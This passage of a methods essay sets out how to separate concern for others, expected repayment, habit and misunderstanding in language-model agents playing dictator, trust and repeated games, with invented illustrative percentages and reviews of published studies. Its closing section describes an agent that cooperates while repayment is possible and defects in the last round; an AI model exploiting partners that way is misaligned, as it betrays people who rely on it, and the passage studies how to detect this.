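| Let the recipient respond (50 − 35) | 15 | Expected repayment within the round |
| Add later rounds (75 − 50) | 25 | Pull of future rounds |

Some of the last 25 points may not be strategic cooperation. Adding later rounds also raised giving by 5 points when the recipient could not send anything back, which expected repayment cannot explain. The model may have carried over a habit from lasting relationships or misread the rules. Subtracting those 5 points leaves 20 that depend on both later rounds and a partner who can respond.

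### Do the parts add up?

This breakdown assumes that each motive changes the same share of choices whatever other motives are present, which can easily be false. For the earlier sender with α = 0.2, the gift required both some concern and some expected repayment, but in the table it would count entirely as an effect of expected repayment.

A seventh condition can test for such an interaction. The 12 points go into an account that nobody owns, and the account pays back the same share that a recipient would. If the effects are additive, 30 percent of choices should be gifts (15 from the default and 15 from repayment). If the share of gifts stays at 15 percent, repayment matters only when someone else also benefits. The prompt has to state the same return for the account and the recipient, since the model's choices might otherwise reflect a higher expected return from one of them.

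Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, ran a similar comparison with characters played by GPT-4. The characters could take a fixed sum or accept a risk with a 46 percent chance of success. Of these characters, 21 percent accepted the risk when it was a gamble and 72 percent when it depended on another person's choice. People showed a smaller gap in an earlier experiment, at 29 and 54 percent. Because the odds were equal, GPT-4's 51-point gap reflects something about the presence of a person, which could be concern or a learned preference for sounding trusting.

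Percentages also have a ceiling. If a model gives 90 percent of the time in the control, where nobody benefits, adding a recipient can raise that rate by at most 10 points, however altruistic the model is. Researchers should therefore use a pilot run to find a gift that the model rarely makes in the control.

Interactions can also involve the model's assigned role. In Ou and colleagues' trust games, the combined effects of model, role and game on the amount sent were about as large as the effect of role alone. So a breakdown for one model in one role may not hold for another model or role.

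### Several prices of giving

The 20 points that appear when the study adds a recipient may come from concern or from a norm. To separate them, the researcher keeps the single-round version without a response and changes how much the recipient gains. The percentages are again invented:

| Model gives up | Recipient gains | Giving pays if α is above | Share of choices that are gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
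| 4 | 0 | Never pays | 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 24% |
| 4 | 12 | 1/3 | 35% |
| 4 | 24 | 1/6 | 48% |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 90% |

In the top row, a recipient is present but gains nothing, and giving is still 5 percentage points above the control, so the recipient's gain can't explain those 5 points. The other 15 points appear only as the gain rises to 12, which is better evidence of concern for the recipient. If the model gave 35 percent of the time in each of the first four rows, a habit or norm would explain its gifts better.

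A gradual rise like this one, rather than a switch at a single price, would mean that the model's choices are noisy or that its threshold changes with the wording. The researcher should therefore report a range for α.

The bottom row, where the giver loses no points, shows whether losing points affects giving. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports that no paper had compared an allocation between others in which the allocator loses nothing with an otherwise identical one in which the allocator gives something up.

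Multiplying every amount by 10 is another check, because it leaves all the thresholds for α unchanged. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, scaled the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in this way. As the stakes fell, GPT-4o became more selfish and Mistral Large became less selfish, and neither change fits a constant α.

### The last round

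The repeated game can also show how an agent behaves when it has nothing left to gain. Reuben and Suetens asked people to decide what they would do if the round was the last and what they would do if more rounds followed. With a language model, the researcher can copy the conversation after four rounds and change only what comes next. All copies can contain the same record of gifts and repayments, but that record may then include moves the model did not make.

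Suppose the model gives 80 percent of the time in copies where the game will probably continue. In other copies, the model reads that this is the last round and that the recipient can't send anything back, and it gives only 45 percent of the time. The 35-point drop measures how much of the giving depended on a return, now or later.

The remaining 45 percent is 10 points above the 35 percent in the single-round version with the same payoffs. The model may be repaying four rounds of good treatment, or repeating its earlier answer. To help distinguish these, a third set of copies gives the last gift to a stranger. Reciprocity towards the old partner is the better explanation if giving drops to 35 percent, and habit is more likely if it stays at 45.

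### Checking understanding and expectations

*Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015) describes a simple comprehension check that human participants took before a dictator game. They had to pick the transfer that would earn them the most and the one that would earn the other person the most. Anyone who got either question wrong could not continue. A model should also answer whether the recipient can respond and whether its own choice can influence anyone else's choice.

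Huynh and colleagues' experiment shows why this check is necessary. The numbers in their game were penalties, which players should keep low. With the Vietnamese prompt and the smallest payoffs, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have tried to maximize them. Without a check, a researcher could easily mistake that error for a social preference.

Ou and colleagues tested whether the model understood the rules before it played and corrected wrong answers with examples, but those corrections stayed in the conversation during the game, where they could affect the model's choices. Testing the model's understanding in a separate copy of the conversation avoids this problem. If a model often misunderstands a wording, the researcher should rewrite it before looking at how much the model gives.

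Researchers can use the same copies to ask the model how many more rounds it expects and how much it expects back. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that judged cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against backward induction, which requires players to know when the game ends. The game always lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts gave only the current round number. Average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent through round 15, and models that expected the game to continue could have had a selfish reason to cooperate.

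### How many decisions, and how many wordings?

Suppose the researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions, with giving near 50 percent and the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of independent decisions needed in each condition is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Six conditions require about 2,340 decisions in total. Detecting a 5-point difference requires four times as many decisions per condition. The estimate of strategic cooperation compares two differences, so detecting 10 points there takes about 780 decisions in each of its four conditions.

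Asking one prompt 390 times does not meet this requirement. It gives a precise estimate of how often the model gives under that wording, but the rate might differ under another wording, and more repetitions can't reveal that difference. Several games in one reply are even less independent. Ou and colleagues collected 600 to 700 single-round games for each model and role, but each request produced 30 games, so each set of games came from little more than 20 requests.

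The remedy is to write many versions of the prompt and use each one in every condition, so that a wording which raises giving everywhere cancels out. Suppose the true difference between two conditions varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting an average difference of 10 points then takes roughly the following:

| Answers per wording in each condition | Wordings needed | Total decisions per condition |
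|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 420 |
| 10 | 70 | 700 |
| 40 | 41 | 1,640 |

New wordings are therefore worth more than repeated answers. Even with unlimited repetitions, the study would still need about 31 wordings.

*Benevolent Dictators?* had ten, all written by hand because its authors doubted that a model could reliably generate neutral ones. Tone matters too. In *Sparks of Rationality*, models that reasoned before answering gave more in the dictator game when the experimenters induced sadness. The researcher should also count refusals and unreadable answers in each condition, since dropping them can change the rates.

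For later rounds, each whole game counts as one observation, because its rounds influence each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this by measuring changes over whole runs. Only one of its twelve models reproduced the human decline in public goods contributions. In the same game, the contributions of a simple program that cooperates conditionally fell from 48 to 7 percent of its tokens, so the set-up could produce a decline. A researcher can test the combined study in the same way, by first running programs with a known α, a fixed habit or a purely selfish strategy through every condition. The calculation needs to recover those known motives before it can be relied on to recover a model's.

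### What published studies leave out

Xie and colleagues came closest to this design, because they repeated Cox's comparison as well as running the gamble. GPT-4's characters sent $6.90 out of $10 when the recipient could repay them and $6.30 when the recipient could not. The possibility of repayment therefore added only $0.60, compared with $2.34 for Cox's students. The $6.30 could reflect concern for the recipient or a default amount, because a recipient benefited in both versions. We can't use the gamble to tell which, since it was a different decision with different payoffs. They also ran a repeated trust game with 16 pairs, but they used it to study patterns across rounds and did not measure how having more rounds ahead changes the first gift.

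In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) used a dictator game, a single-round trust game and a seven-round trust game, with characters based on a worldwide survey. They describe the dictator's transfer as "purely altruistic", which they could establish only with a control in which nobody benefits. In their ultimatum games, offers averaged 41.0 percent in the single-round game and 40.0 percent in the first round of the ten-round game, so the prospect of more rounds hardly affected the opening offer. By the tenth round, the average offer had fallen to 26.9 percent. They caution that results from one model and one language are only one of many possible outcomes.

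Other studies vary the horizon along with other factors. *FAIRGAME* (2025) combined known and unknown numbers of rounds with different languages and personalities in the prisoner's dilemma. Penalties were higher when the number was unknown, the opposite of what we would expect from backward induction. Both players could respond to each other throughout, so the experiment can't separate concern for the other player from expected repayment. Hu and colleagues varied both the horizon and visibility, but had only three groups in each combination.

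| Study | Control with no beneficiary | Recipient with and without a response | Horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | A gamble, with different payoffs | Yes | One round and repeated, as separate tests |
| Guan and colleagues | No | Yes | One round and seven |
| Ou and colleagues | No | No | One round, six, or up to six |
| *FAIRGAME* | No | No | Known and unknown number of rounds |
| Hu and colleagues | No | No | Ten rounds or indefinite, then one with strangers |

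### Which design for which purpose?

To estimate α, a researcher needs only one round, a recipient that can't respond, several prices and the control in which nobody benefits. Later rounds would require more decisions and add expected repayment to the measurement without making the estimate more accurate.

Repeated play is the better choice for predicting how an agent will behave in a lasting relationship. For that purpose α may hardly matter, because a selfish agent that expects repayment can be a dependable partner for as long as the relationship lasts. The test should use the kinds of partner and the lengths of relationship that the agent will actually meet, since a result at one δ is a poor guide to results at another. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied δ from 0.70 to 0.95 in a repeated trust game. Most models earned the most per round when games averaged about 13 rounds. Beyond that,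 longer games helped some models and hurt others, and the ranking changed.

The last-round copies are needed to detect exploitation at the end, which an average cooperation rate can hide. A model that cooperates for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth has a 90 percent cooperation rate, the same as a model that has a 90 percent chance of cooperating in each round. Affonso also points out that strategic cooperation can produce the same average as cooperation for its own sake and still fail when the game ends. The test should include endings that the prompt announces and ones that the agent has to work out, for example from a budget that is nearly used up, because an agent at work may never be told that its next task is the last.
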